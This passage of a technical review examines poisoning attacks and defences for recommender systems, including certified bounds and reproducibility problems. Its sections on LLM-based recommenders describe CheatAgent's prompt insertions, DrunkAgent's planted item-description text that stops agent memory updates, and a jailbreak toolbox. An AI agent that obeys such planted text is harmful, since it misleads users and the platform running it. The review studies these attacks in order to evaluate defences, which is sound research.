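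They also found that attacks on LightGCN affected a larger share of the users whose histories the model fitted well. Their explanation is that a model that learns a user's patterns closely also learns the false connections an attacker has planted. Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), therefore applies larger changes to the vectors of well-fitted users than to those of other users.

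The evidence for this link has a weakness, because Zhang and colleagues count a user as affected whenever a target item is in the user's top 50, even if it would have been there without the attack. Some changes between checks may also be ordinary movement around rank 50 as the model trains. Comparing each user's list with one from a model trained on clean data would separate these effects from the attack's.

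Zhang and colleagues report that VAT reduced the average success of attacks by 21.53% and improved the average quality of recommendations by 12.36%. If the first figure is a relative reduction, nearly four fifths of the attacks' success remained. VAT would still be worth using if the gain in quality holds up, since a platform would benefit from better recommendations even without an attack.

### Three defences on the same data

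Adversarial poisoning training (APT), which Chenwang Wu and co-authors published in 2021, changes the training data instead of the vectors. The defender adds fake users designed to help the model fit the data well and so reduce the influence of the attacker's fake users. The defender can choose profiles that help the model because they have access to the real one.

Xie and colleagues compared APT with a PCA filter and with PamaCF, which resembles VAT but sets the size of each user's change according to the scale of the user's vector. The table shows the targets' HR@10 on MovieLens-1M for attacks on all users.

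| Victim | Attack | No defence | PCA filter | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF with BPR | RevAdv | 0.0125 | 0.0121 | 0.0113 | 0.0119 |
| MF with BPR | RevAdv with SharpAP | 0.0181 | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 |
| LightGCN | RevAdv | 0.0186 | 0.0184 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 |
| LightGCN | RevAdv with SharpAP | 0.0259 | 0.0241 | 0.0253 | 0.0216 |

Every defence lowered the hit ratio, but SharpAP still had a higher hit ratio against each defence than plain RevAdv had with no defence. Xie and colleagues report that SharpAP's fake users were scattered among the genuine ones in a plot of the learned vectors, while RevAdv's formed tight clusters. The scattering may make SharpAP's fake users harder to filter out, although the PCA filter reduced SharpAP's hit ratio by more than it reduced RevAdv's.

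The reductions look small partly because the targets were already in some lists before the attack. RevAdv raised HR@10 on LightGCN by 22%, which implies a value of about 0.0152 before the attack. By the rank improvement measure, PamaCF therefore removed a little over half of RevAdv's effect and about 40% of SharpAP's. APT removed about half of RevAdv's effect but only about 6% of SharpAP's.

PamaCF's results were similar when the attacker used SharpAP to promote popular films to women but not men. PamaCF removed about 51% of the attack's effect on the gap between the two groups' hit ratios for MF with BPR, and 38% for LightGCN.

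Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. The PCA filter's effect on RevAdv against LightGCN amounts to about one user in 6,014. Xie and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs, but in their main test HR@20 for this attack and model varied by about 0.003 around its average. The table also doesn't show how much each defence reduced accuracy for genuine users, so it isn't enough to decide which one a platform should choose.

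### Attacks that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, an attacker who knows that a platform removes accounts with too many obscure items can choose profiles that promote the target while staying below the limit. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, describe a cat-and-mouse game in which each new defence stops existing attacks until someone designs one that evades it. They cite earlier attacks that adjusted fake users' ratings to avoid detectors based on statistical patterns.

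Testing a detector on attacks it hasn't seen is useful, but such attacks aren't necessarily adaptive. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *SemanticShield* that their detector worked well on six attacks and generalised to unseen ones. It first picks out suspicious users with behavioural checks that need little computation. A small language model, fine-tuned for this task, then uses item titles and descriptions to check whether the items in each suspect's history make sense together.

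Item text gives the detector evidence that the interaction matrix doesn't contain. A history that combines baby clothes, motorcycle parts and a textbook on tax law may look suspicious even if each item has ordinary popularity. But an attacker who knows about the check could choose related items, as the segment attack already does. The language model also receives only the profiles that the behavioural checks flag, so if those checks caught only 30% of the fakes, the complete system couldn't catch more than 30%.

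The AGAS experiments by Nguyen and colleagues provide more direct evidence of detectors failing. The attacker tries to raise the target's hit ratio while keeping the fake profiles' measured abnormality below a set limit. AGAS slows down, for example, when its accounts overlap too heavily.

The paper tests five detectors against AGAS and three earlier attacks, including AgentSA, which gives each fake account its own language-model agent. Of the detectors, BaseDetect uses profile statistics, DHAGCN uses connections in the interaction graph, and GAGE and MD-CBA look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The fifth, called PCASelectUsers in the paper, comes from the same line of work as RecAD's PCASelectUser. The table gives each detector's recall on MovieLens-1M.

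| Detector | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseDetect | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.330 |
| DHAGCN | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.315 |
| PCASelectUsers | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.285 |
| GAGE | 0.615 | 0.900 | 0.738 | 0.295 |
| MD-CBA | 0.600 | 0.905 | 0.722 | 0.285 |

Across all five datasets, the detectors found between 26% and 34.5% of AGAS's accounts. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to AGAS's division of roles, which makes most accounts' activity look ordinary and breaks up synchronised behaviour.

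The test conditions make it hard to say how these detectors would perform on a real service. Nguyen and colleagues don't state what share of profiles in the detection test were fake, but their published scores imply about half when the attack was AGAS. For BaseDetect on MovieLens-1M, the scores imply 49% with AGAS and 35% with PoisonRec. Elsewhere in the paper, the attack budget ranges only from 0.5% to 3%.

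The scores also imply that BaseDetect wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine users in the PoisonRec test and 59% in the AGAS test. Its accuracy against AGAS was 37%, lower than a coin toss would give. Better-camouflaged fakes are harder to detect, but that alone doesn't explain why BaseDetect flagged so many more genuine users. One possible reason is that it flags a fixed number of profiles, so when it misses more fakes, it flags more genuine users instead.

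In the PoisonRec test, PCASelectUsers found about three quarters of the fake profiles from the three earlier attacks, whereas RecAD's version found at most 6% on the same film ratings. The two tests used different attacks, but the detectors also flagged very different numbers of profiles. The scores imply that PCASelectUsers flagged about 28% of all profiles in the PoisonRec test and less than 2% in RecAD's. Flagging more profiles tends to raise recall, so a detector's recall is hard to interpret without the number it flagged.

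AGAS adapts only to general signs of suspicion and doesn't use the five detectors to improve its profiles. A stricter test would let the attacker run the platform's own detector on each profile before submitting it. Robust training needs the same kind of test, with an attacker who optimises fake profiles against a surrogate model trained with APR or VAT.

### Certified bounds

Jia and colleagues designed PORE to end this cycle with a guarantee that covers every possible set of fake ratings. They call a recommender $(e,r)$-provably robust for a user $u$ if

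$$\min_{M'}\left|I_u\cap A(M',u)\right|\ge r$$

Here $M'$ is any matrix made by adding at most $e$ fake users to the genuine data, and $A(M',u)$ is the list of $N$ items that the recommender then produces for user $u$. If $I_u$ is the list the user would have received without an attack, at least $r$ of its items must remain. With $N=10$ and $r=7$, an attacker with $e$ accounts can replace at most three items.

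PORE achieves this by voting. It draws many random samples of $s$ users, trains a recommender on each sample and recommends the items that appear most often in the resulting lists. The attacker can't influence a recommender trained on a sample with no fake users. If most samples are clean, the attacker can change only a limited number of votes, and the proof uses this limit to derive a value of $r$ for each user.

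Smaller samples are more likely to contain no fake accounts, but they give each recommender less data to learn from. Suppose a service has 6,040 genuine users and an attacker adds 10 fake accounts. About 71% of samples of 200 users would contain no fakes. With 60 fake accounts, the share would fall to about 13%. Reducing the samples to 50 users would raise it to 61%.

PORE requires a lot of computation mainly because it has to train many recommenders. It can't train one on every possible sample, so it trains a manageable number and estimates bounds on how often each item would appear. It can train them in parallel, but each one makes recommendations only for the users in its own sample. With samples of 200 from about 6,000 users, 1,000 recommenders would produce an average of only about 33 lists per user.

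Jia and colleagues tested PORE on three MovieLens datasets, using an item-based neighbourhood method and a BPR model as the base recommenders. They report that, without an attack, PORE's recommendations were about as accurate as those of an ordinary recommender trained on all the data.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the genuine ratings, the algorithm and its parameters, and has each fake account rate any number of items. An adaptive attack therefore can't break it without using more than $e$ fake accounts. Like Resnick and Sami's influence limits, the guarantee assumes a limit on the number of fake accounts but doesn't require the platform to identify them.

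PORE's guarantee is for untargeted attacks, and a shilling attack can still succeed under it. Even if nine of a user's ten recommendations are certain to remain, the attacker could get the target item into the tenth place. Since the theorem allows $I_u$ to be any set of items, a platform could in principle choose every item except a suspected target and calculate whether $r$ equals $N$. If it does, the target can't enter that user's list, but if $r$ is even one below $N$, the target could still take a place. The platform would have to repeat the calculation for each item it wanted to protect against.

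## Recommenders built on language models

PORE's guarantee depends on how many fake accounts an attacker can add. An attacker may not need any against a recommender that takes text as input, because a seller can change that input by editing a product description.

### What a language model adds to the input

LightGCN recommends films using only records of who watched them. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can use a film's title and plot. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey from June, distinguishes between recommenders in which the language model picks the items and conventional recommenders that use it for supporting tasks, such as turning descriptions into vectors. Most of the attack experiments target language models that pick the items themselves.

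A recommender built on a language model receives a prompt, a written request that combines fixed instructions with the user's history. P5, one of the earliest examples, represents each item as a number. TALLRec uses item titles and predicts whether the user will like another item by answering yes or no. AgentCF gives each user and each item its own agent, a language model with a plain-language memory that it rewrites after each interaction.

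| Input | Who normally controls it | How an attacker might influence it |
|---|---|---|
| User's history | The user | Clickbait, forged requests or a stolen account |
| Item title and description | The seller | Editing the text |
| Reviews | Anyone with an account | Posting fake reviews, which a language model can write |
| Prompt template | The platform | Breaking into the platform's systems |
| Agent's memory | The agent | Text or interactions that the agent takes in |

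Unlike a fake profile, a changed history or description can affect the next recommendation without retraining. Researchers call this an evasion attack because it alters only the model's input.

### Small changes to the prompt

*CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a few insertions in a user's prompt can reduce a recommender's accuracy. The attack finds the parts of the prompt that matter most to the prediction and uses a second language model to propose words or items to insert there. It keeps up to three insertions, choosing those that reduce accuracy most.

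CheatAgent is an untargeted attack, so the hit ratio here measures accuracy, and a successful attack lowers it. The table shows HR@10 for P5.

| Dataset | No attack | Three random items | CheatAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.3055 | 0.2940 | 0.1132 |
| LastFM (music) | 0.0606 | 0.0550 | 0.0257 |
| Taobao (shopping) | 0.1704 | 0.1512 | 0.1229 |

The attack removed 63% of the hits on MovieLens-1M, 58% on LastFM and 28% on Taobao. It also reduced TALLRec's accuracy on MovieLens-1M.

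P5 tolerated random errors fairly well but failed when an attacker chose the errors for their effect. Inserting three random films reduced its hits on MovieLens-1M by only 4%. The LastFM hit ratios fit a test of about 1,090 users, so the loss there was about six users' hits. These results don't support Ning and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the random insertions, that recommenders built on language models are highly vulnerable.

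The paper calls the setting black-box, but the attacker can query the victim model repeatedly, see the probabilities it assigns, and measure the attack's progress against the item the user really wanted next. On P5, the first stage alone compares a hundred candidate insertions. An outsider on a shopping site sees only a list of products and doesn't know what another user will buy next.

### Cleaning the history before the model reads it

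In *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) accept that attackers usually can't reach the prompt template, so they limited CheatAgent to inserting items into users' histories. It did about as much damage to P5 as it had without that limit, so keeping the template secure would not have protected the model. HR@10 fell to 0.1171 on MovieLens-1M, 0.0239 on LastFM and 0.1099 on Taobao.

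Their defence, RETURN, looks for items that don't belong in a history. It first counts how often pairs of items appear a given number of places apart in other users' histories. It then gives the item in place $i$ of the user's history the score

$$A_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_z C_{iz}}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the count for the items in places $i$ and $j$ at the distance between them, and the sum over $z$ covers the whole catalogue. A tie between two dresses and a pair of heels would probably score low.

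RETURN deletes suspicious items with a score of zero and replaces other low-scoring items with ones that fit the rest of the history. Because the number of items an attacker inserted is unknown, it makes ten cleaned versions of the history with different numbers of edits, gets recommendations for each and combines them by voting.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack on history | Attack with RETURN | Share of loss recovered |
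|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.3055 | 0.1171 | 0.2091 | 49% |
| LastFM | 0.0606 | 0.0239 | 0.0385 | 40% |
| Taobao | 0.1704 | 0.1099 | 0.1384 | 47% |

RETURN recovered a little under half of the lost hits in these tests. It recovered 82% on MovieLens-1M when P5 used random film numbers, but random numbering had already halved P5's accuracy on clean data. On LastFM, recovery fell to 19% when the attacker inserted five items.

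Defences borrowed from chatbots did worse. Adding an instruction to P5's prompt to filter out noise left HR@10 on MovieLens-1M at 0.1073, slightly lower than with no defence. Deleting three items at random raised HR@10 to 0.1526, which suggests that the attack depends on a precise combination of items.

Ning and colleagues present clickbait as the real-world version of this attack, because users who fall for it add unwanted items to their own histories. But someone who posts clickbait can't choose which three items each person clicks or where those items appear in the history. In a separate test on LastFM, random insertions removed only about two of P5's 66 hits, and RETURN recovered neither. Ordinary clickbait probably does more damage than random items and less than CheatAgent.

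RETURN also relies on its reference data being clean, and in these experiments that data was the recommender's training set. If fake accounts had repeatedly paired an obscure tie with popular dresses, RETURN would treat the tie as normal and might add it to other people's histories as a replacement. An attacker who knew about the check could also try to avoid detection by inserting only items that often appear together. The experiments did not test either case.

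### Planting text in an agent's memory

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get the Agents Drunk* that CheatAgent gives its attacker unrealistic powers. They say an outsider can't rewrite the prompt template or easily insert a record into the middle of a chronological history. Their attack, DrunkAgent, changes only the target item's description, which sellers on sites such as Amazon write themselves.

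One part of the altered description makes the item attractive to the recommender, and the other stops the item's agent from updating its memory, so that later interactions don't overwrite the planted text. The attacker prepares both parts using a small Llama 3 model as a surrogate, without querying the victim.

The attacked recommenders were AgentCF and two variants, one that retrieves relevant memories and one that accounts for the order of a user's interactions. The data came from three Amazon categories, each cut to about 100 users to save money. For each user, the recommender ranked the target item against nine others. The table shows the target's HR@1, the share of users for whom it ranked first, before and after the attack.

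| Victim | CDs and vinyl | Office products | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCF | 0.051 → 0.404 | 0.031 → 0.245 | 0.041 → 0.227 |
| AgentCF with retrieval | 0.051 → 0.313 | 0.051 → 0.184 | 0.021 → 0.134 |
| Sequential AgentCF | 0.040 → 0.495 | 0.031 → 0.143 | 0.010 → 0.144 |

On CDs, the attack raised the number of AgentCF users for whom the target ranked first from 5 to 40, out of 99. It failed for at least half the users in every test, although Yang and colleagues write that it always pushes the target to the top. When it worked, the target usually went straight to first place. Only three more AgentCF users had the CD in second or third.

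With ten candidates, a random order would put the target first for 10% of users. The targets started well below that, and in the weakest result the attack raised a target to first place for only 13% of users. The experiment also skips a step that a real shop needs, which is selecting a few candidates from thousands of products before a language model ranks them.

Paraphrasing the descriptions with another language model, OpenAI's o1, didn't stop the attack, and on office products the target did even better afterwards. This is plausible, since the attack depends on the meaning of the planted text, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve.

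### A misleading description with no fake user

DrunkAgent isn't a shilling attack as strictly defined, because it adds no fake profiles and every row of the interaction matrix stays genuine. The closest equivalent among attacks on conventional recommenders is altering a product's photograph.

Suppose a seller describes a kettle as the most popular choice among customers after selling only three. LightGCN doesn't process description text, so the claim can raise the kettle's score only if shoppers believe it and click. A language-model recommender may rank the kettle higher before any shopper has seen the page. The June survey by Wang and colleagues describes an attack that adds such claims to descriptions, and classes it as a textual attack, separate from fake accounts and ratings.

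AgentCF makes the boundary less clear because the description becomes the item agent's first memory. A successful attack makes a lasting change to what the system has stored about the item, much like poisoned training data. Data poisoning is a reasonable name for this, but calling it shilling would hide the fact that the attacker needed no accounts. The attack would be shilling if a fake account posted a review that the recommender read.

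The label also affects how researchers report results. DrunkAgent adds no fake users, so a detector that looks for them will find none, and the attack's budget is zero when counted in accounts. A fair test would limit how much text the attacker may change and report these attacks separately from those that add profiles.

### Agents that pass text to one another

In AgentCF, planted text can spread because user and item agents update their memories when they interact. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the University of Oxford, measured how far it spreads. The researchers ran AgentCF with 100 MovieLens users, varying the number of films each user agent handled per turn from one to three and the size of the catalogue from 200 films down to 50.

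In one set of tests, the attacker controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents and used them to spread an unusual idea, such as an obscure film genre. Another language model judged whether the idea had entered the other agents' memories. Increasing the number of films per turn from one to three raised the share of affected item agents from 56.6% to 75.0%, but the share of affected user agents stayed between 30% and 33%. Shrinking the catalogue from 200 films to 50 raised the share of affected item agents from 48.0% to 76.9%.

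A defence that learns to spot attacking agents and cut them off reduced the share of affected user agents to between 3% and 12%. It protected item agents much less. With one film per turn, 59.9% of them were affected with the defence and 56.6% without it.

Hu and colleagues also adapted CheatAgent and DrunkAgent to this setting. The DrunkAgent version spread much further than an attack that only altered the wording of item text. They attribute this to agents rewriting their memories as fluent summaries, which corrects odd spellings but preserves planted ideas. They measured the spread of an idea and not the target's place in anyone's recommendations, so this doesn't replicate the original results.

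The number of films per turn also changed the task. An agent given one film labelled it as liked or not, an agent given two chose between them, and an agent given three ranked them. Part of the apparent effect of connectivity may therefore come from the different prompts. The researchers acknowledge this and list statistical tests over repeated runs as future work.

### How old the tested models are

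The P5 tests used T5, from 2019, and TALLRec used the first LLaMA, from 2023. The systems DrunkAgent attacked ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, also from 2023. All three models were more than three years old by October 2026, so these attack results may not hold for a recommender built on a current model.

Hu and colleagues give some evidence that an attack's success depends on the language model. Their main tests used Qwen3-235B, from 2025, and they repeated one attack with four other models. The attack was less effective against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, than against Mixtral 8×7B, from 2023. Hu and colleagues suggest that newer models have more knowledge of the world and so correct planted misinformation when they update their memories. That explanation is more plausible for an odd claim about film genres than for a flattering product description, which a model may be unable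 to check.

### What a test pipeline would need

A library for these recommenders would have to store the original and altered versions of every title, description and review alongside the interaction matrix. It would also need to record who could have made each change. Otherwise, a seller's edit and a change to the platform's own instructions could appear in the same table as if they were equally easy to make.

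The published experiment also has to include the prompt template, with the order of the candidate items. According to the June survey, language models tend to favour items near the start of the list, which conventional recommenders normally don't. A target that moves from eighth to first in the prompt could therefore rise in the ranking without any attack. Shuffling the candidates and averaging the results would separate the effect of position from the effect of the attack.

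Researchers would also need to keep the exact model version fixed. A name such as gpt-3.5-turbo isn't enough, because a provider can change or withdraw the model behind it. Open weights that anyone can store are safer for a test that others want to repeat years later.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each test needs several samples. The DrunkAgent experiments used one seed and set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so they don't show how much the result would vary on a service with a higher temperature. The small number of users also adds uncertainty. An HR@1 of 0.404 from 99 users has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

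Measuring how natural altered text looks is harder. Yang and colleagues use perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a language model. DrunkAgent's descriptions had lower perplexity than those of rival attacks, but a fluent sentence addressed to a software agent would still look strange in a guitar listing. Ning and colleagues compare the meaning of the whole prompt before and after CheatAgent alters it, and they attribute the high similarity mainly to the limit of three insertions. Asking people to pick out altered listings from a mixed set would be a more direct test.

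According to their documentation, RecAD, ARLib and ShillingREC are built around ratings and clicks, and their attacks produce fake interactions. Their published experiments and lists of victim models don't include a recommender that reads prompts or keeps a written memory. Testing one would require adding text attacks and language-model victims, but the libraries' configuration files and stored datasets would still be useful.

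No shared benchmark for attacks on these recommenders seems to have been established by late 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues still listed comprehensive benchmarks as future work. They also criticised current robustness measures for recording only the final damage, not whether the prompt, the retrieved data or the model's reasoning had failed. Hu and colleagues cite ASB and TAMAS, which test attacks on software agents in general, and AgentRecBench, which covers recommendation by agents. For their own study, they built a test system with six attacks and four defences and released the code, which could be a starting point for a shared benchmark.

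### Recommenders that train on users' devices

Federated recommenders don't fit a central pipeline either, because each user's history stays on their own device. The device trains a copy of the model and sends only the resulting changes to a server that combines them. A library therefore has no central matrix to add fake rows to, and a detector has no user profiles to inspect. An attacker can also corrupt those changes directly.

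A realistic test would have to simulate the rounds of training, the share of devices the attacker controls and the rule for combining updates. Sparse data could also help the attacker. If only the devices of people who have used an item send changes to its vector, an attacker targeting an obscure item has few genuine updates to outweigh.

Such tests take more computation when the recommender uses a language model, because these models are large. The June survey describes FELLRec, which reduces the computation by having each device train a small add-on module instead of the whole model. A test of FELLRec would need to attack both the modules and the rule that combines them.

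## What a repeatable test can and cannot establish

A shared library lets a second team run the same attack on the same data and compare the hit ratios. If they match, the original team probably reported its results accurately. But a match doesn't show that the experiment answered the question people care about, such as whether a platform's defence would stop a real attacker.

### Repeatable, reproducible, replicable and valid

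The Association for Computing Machinery's guide *Artifact Review and Badging* distinguishes three terms. A result is repeatable if the original researchers can get it again, reproducible if an independent group can get it with the original researchers' code and data, and replicable if an independent group can get it with code and data it developed itself.

Suppose a team runs AUSH against LightGCN in RecAD. If the team reruns its script and gets the same hit ratio, it has repeated the result. If another lab runs the same script and gets the same hit ratio, it has reproduced the result. If a lab writes its own version of the attack and the recommender and still gets the same hit ratio, it has replicated the result. Older papers may use "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped the two definitions to match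 other sciences.

Anyone repeating a test also has to decide how closely the results must match. The reviewing advice on secartifacts, a site about research artifacts in computer security, gives a rule of thumb of 5%, which is too strict for attack tests with few hits. In RecAD's MovieLens-1M test, the AIA attack reached an HR@10 of 0.0078, or about 46 users, and 5% of that is about two users. Chance alone would typically shift a count of 46 by about seven, so a faithful rerun with a different random seed would often fail.

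A test is valid if its result supports the conclusion researchers draw from it, but even an invalid test can be perfectly repeatable. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined KGIN, a recommender published with its own split of a music dataset into training and test data. Data leaked between the two parts for 17,290 of the 23,566 users. On this split, KGIN found more of the hidden test items than ItemKNN, a simple neighbourhood method. Rerunning the original files will reproduce that result, leak included, but after Shehzad and colleagues removed the duplicates and split the data again, ItemKNN did better.

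Shehzad and colleagues ran the original code for DCCF, a graph recommender from 2023, on three datasets, and all 12 accuracy figures came within 5% of the published ones. But simple methods did better once the researchers tuned them with 35 to 50 trials each. On Gowalla, DCCF placed 18.9% of users' hidden items in their top 20, compared with 23.5% for ItemKNN. Shehzad and colleagues write that every baseline beat DCCF, but their results show one exception, a method that recommends the most popular items to everyone. DCCF's numbers were reproducible, but they were poor evidence of progress because the competing models in the original comparison were badly tuned.

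### How often recommender results can be reproduced

In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach published *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, a study of 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often outperformed six of these seven.

Six years later, Shehzad and colleagues got the code for five of 13 papers (38%) running, almost the same rate as in 2019. Two of the five models, DCCF and BIGCF, gave results close to the published ones. A third, DGCF, came close only with settings that another team had found. KGIN and IDS4NR didn't match their published results. None of the five teams had shared the code for its baselines, so nobody could check how the teams had tuned them.

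Thirteen papers from one specialised area are a small sample, and neither study covered attacks or defences. More can go wrong in an attack paper, though, because each result depends on an attack and a target list as well as a recommender.

In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed the papers that the RecSys conference accepted for its reproducibility track between 2020 and 2025. Only 17 of the 50 papers they analysed set out to redo a single earlier study. Those 17 usually kept the original datasets and changed the algorithms or measures, so they were better at checking a method than at testing whether its results hold elsewhere. Even in this track, 29 of the 50 papers didn't report how they had split their data.

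The RecAD paper is almost certainly in the sample, because the list for 2023 includes a resource paper by Wang and colleagues and RecAD appeared at that year's conference. If so, a reproducibility track accepted a paper that doesn't state the victim model or the attack budget for its main comparison. By February 2026, the paper on the list had six citations. The track's 2026 rules call for better documentation, including the hardware and software environment, but even a complete record of the environment wouldn't have supplied either missing detail.

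Using a shared library doesn't remove every difference between experiments. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, cite evidence that three general recommender libraries, Elliot, RecBole and Cornac, can give significantly different results for the same algorithm with matching settings, even for methods as simple as recommending the most popular items. Hit ratios from RecAD and ARLib may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the attack. One could check this by giving the same set of fake profiles to RecAD, ARLib and ShillingREC, training LightGCN in each, and comparing the target item's hit ratio.

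### Software ageing

Tests also become harder to repeat as their software ages. In the November 2025 copy of ARLib's README, Ma and colleagues require exact versions of several software packages, including PyTorch 1.7.1, from December 2020, and NumPy 1.18.0, from December 2019. NumPy 1.18's ready-made packages only go up to Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in October 2024. A researcher with a new computer has to recreate the old software environment or update the code.

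Listing exact package versions was still right, because results can change when the packages do. But the list doesn't specify the version of ARLib. Its repository has no published releases, so naming "ARLib" in a paper doesn't identify the code used unless the paper also gives the commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the repository.

Shehzad and colleagues recommend containers, which package a program with the software it needs. A container can keep a 2024 experiment running in 2026, although very old software may not work with new graphics processors. Before updating a library, its developers could run a small reference experiment in the container, then repeat it with the new version and investigate any difference.

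The attacks also become outdated. ARLib's README lists none newer than 2023, so it doesn't include SharpAP or AGAS, both from 2026. A container preserves the old attacks, which is more useful for checking an old claim than for testing a new defence.

### What a jailbreak toolbox found

Researchers who test chatbots have had similar trouble with scattered and faulty code. They study jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model produce harmful text despite its safety training. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox for these tests, developed at the Technical University of Munich and the Munich Data Science Institute. The toolbox includes 12 attacks and 13 automated judges that decide whether an answer is harmful.

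Many jailbreak attacks search for a harmful sequence of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Some sequences they find are useless in practice because no typed text would produce them. In 3,000 runs of one attack, the developers' filter caught 2% more of these impossible sequences than earlier code did, and the extra ones appeared in 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to token handling, the filter raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same models, data and attack algorithms as before.

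Faulty attack code can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, and shilling tests face the same risk. For example, an optimisation attack may use fractional ratings until its last step, and a careless conversion to whole stars could ruin the profiles. Six of RecAD's eight attacks left their targets less visible on MovieLens-1M, which could have been due to the methods, chance or the code. Running each attack's original code on the same data would help separate these explanations.

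*AdversariaLLM* also measures an attack's effort in model queries, time and computation, and separates the work of finding a prompt from the work of sampling answers to it. Shilling researchers usually report the number of fake accounts but not how long the attacker searched for good profiles. Search time matters because withstanding a one-minute optimisation attack is much weaker evidence for a defence than withstanding a week-long one.

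The toolbox stores every setting and the full input to the model at each step, but its developers acknowledge that results can still vary between computers. They also found that a model's answer can depend on which other prompts it processes in the same batch. With Llama 3.1 8B, answers generated in batches matched those generated individually 19% of the time with the standard code and 71% with theirs. In recommenders built on language models, a user's recommendations could likewise depend on which other requests the system processes in the same batch.

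### From surviving attacks to being robust

Papers on defences typically test several attacks and report that the defence reduced their effect. Readers may then conclude that the defence is robust, which requires an extra premise:

1. The defence kept the target's exposure low against every attack in the test.
2. No attack the defence will face works better against it than the attacks in the test.
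3. The defence is therefore robust.

The experiment can establish the first premise but not the second, because a defence that survives the listed attacks may still fail against an unlisted one. Suppose a defence withstood all 14 attacks in ARLib's README. Even if these were a random sample of all possible attacks, the defence could still fail against 19% of possible attacks, at the usual 95% confidence level ($0.81^{14}\approx0.05$). Attackers also don't choose at random, so even if only one attack in a thousand works, a competent attacker will look for it.

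This problem is smaller for an ordinary accuracy test, because next month's film viewers will probably resemble last month's, and they won't change their tastes to make the recommender fail.

A defence that does nothing would appear to succeed against an attack that fails without it, such as one that lowers the ranking of the item it was meant to promote. When judging a defence, researchers should therefore count only attacks that work when the defence is switched off.

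A successful attack supports a firmer conclusion than a failed one. If 60 fake accounts raise a film's hit ratio in repeated runs by more than chance would explain, the model has a weakness under those conditions, even if no other attack has been tested. The conclusion is limited to the data, model, budget and attacker knowledge in the test, so it doesn't show that the same 60 accounts would work on a live service.

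A thought experiment shows how much a table of results can leave out. Two detectors, Sieve and Gate, are tested against the same five published attacks. Without a defence, the attacks raise the target's HR@10 from 0.010 to 0.030. Each detector lowers it to 0.012, and the two also score the same on every other measure.

An attacker has studied Sieve's public code but has never seen Gate. Sieve removes accounts with too many obscure items, so the attacker switches to popular fillers and gets an HR@10 of 0.029. Sieve's good score did not reflect this flaw. Gate may have the same flaw, and its score would not reflect it either.

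If the attacker had instead spent a month on Sieve and got no further than 0.013, Sieve would have the better claim to robustness, because someone had seriously tried to break it. The original results table would be the same in both cases, so a platform choosing between the detectors needs to know who tried to break each one, what they knew and how hard they tried. A certified bound, such as PORE's, avoids this problem by covering every attack within its budget, but only for the property it guarantees.

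### Simulated attackers and passive platforms

Without real fraud data, researchers have to simulate attackers, and Cheng and colleagues concede that these simulations can't guarantee a defence will work in production. They add that simulations cover only users, items and ratings, because privacy and platform rules limit what else researchers can imitate. Real fraud may leave other traces or be messier than anything an algorithm generates.

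Researchers could reduce this problem by training a detector on some types of attack and testing it on others. They could also ask volunteers to promote an item on a private copy of a shop, with a fixed number of accounts and a prize for the best result. Platforms could release anonymised records of accounts they had removed for fraud. These records would be valuable but biased, since they would include only the fake accounts that the platform had caught.

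Most experiments add all the fake profiles at once, retrain the model and stop. A real platform might block half the accounts after a week, and the attacker might replace them. Researchers could test this with several rounds of attack, removal and retraining, and report how many accounts the attacker used in total.

Genuine users also respond to the recommendations that an attack changes. Suppose 60 fake accounts put a film in the recommendation lists of 600 people, and 5% of them watch it. The next round of training then includes 30 genuine views, which may keep the film visible after the platform removes the fake accounts. But if those viewers give it one star, a recommender that learns from ratings may recommend it less. A single round cannot show which effect is larger, so a simulation should try a range of plausible responses.

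### Implausible budgets and unrepresentative targets

The 20% budget in ShillingREC's experiments is far above what most attackers could manage on a large service. A model that fails at 20% might withstand 0.5%. Surviving a strong attack at 20% would be better evidence for a defence, but it wouldn't prove that the defence resists smaller attacks, because a detector may find a thousand similar accounts more easily than ten.

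The remedy is a budget curve, a series of results for increasing numbers of fake accounts. It shows how many accounts an attacker needs before the target's exposure begins to rise, and a platform can use the price of an account to estimate what that would cost. Two defences with the same result at 1% fake accounts may differ greatly at 0.1%.

Some of Cheng and colleagues' results appear to depend on a single target item. Testing an attack with one item, even on thousands of users, doesn't show how well it would work with another.

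Suppose an attack raises the hit ratios of five targets by 0, 0, 0, 1 and 24 percentage points. The average gain is 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval across targets runs from about −8 to 18 because the attack worked well on only one target. Researchers should draw targets from several levels of popularity and report the spread. They should also check which items k-core filtering has removed, since those may be the ones most worth attacking.

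### Single seeds and untuned victims

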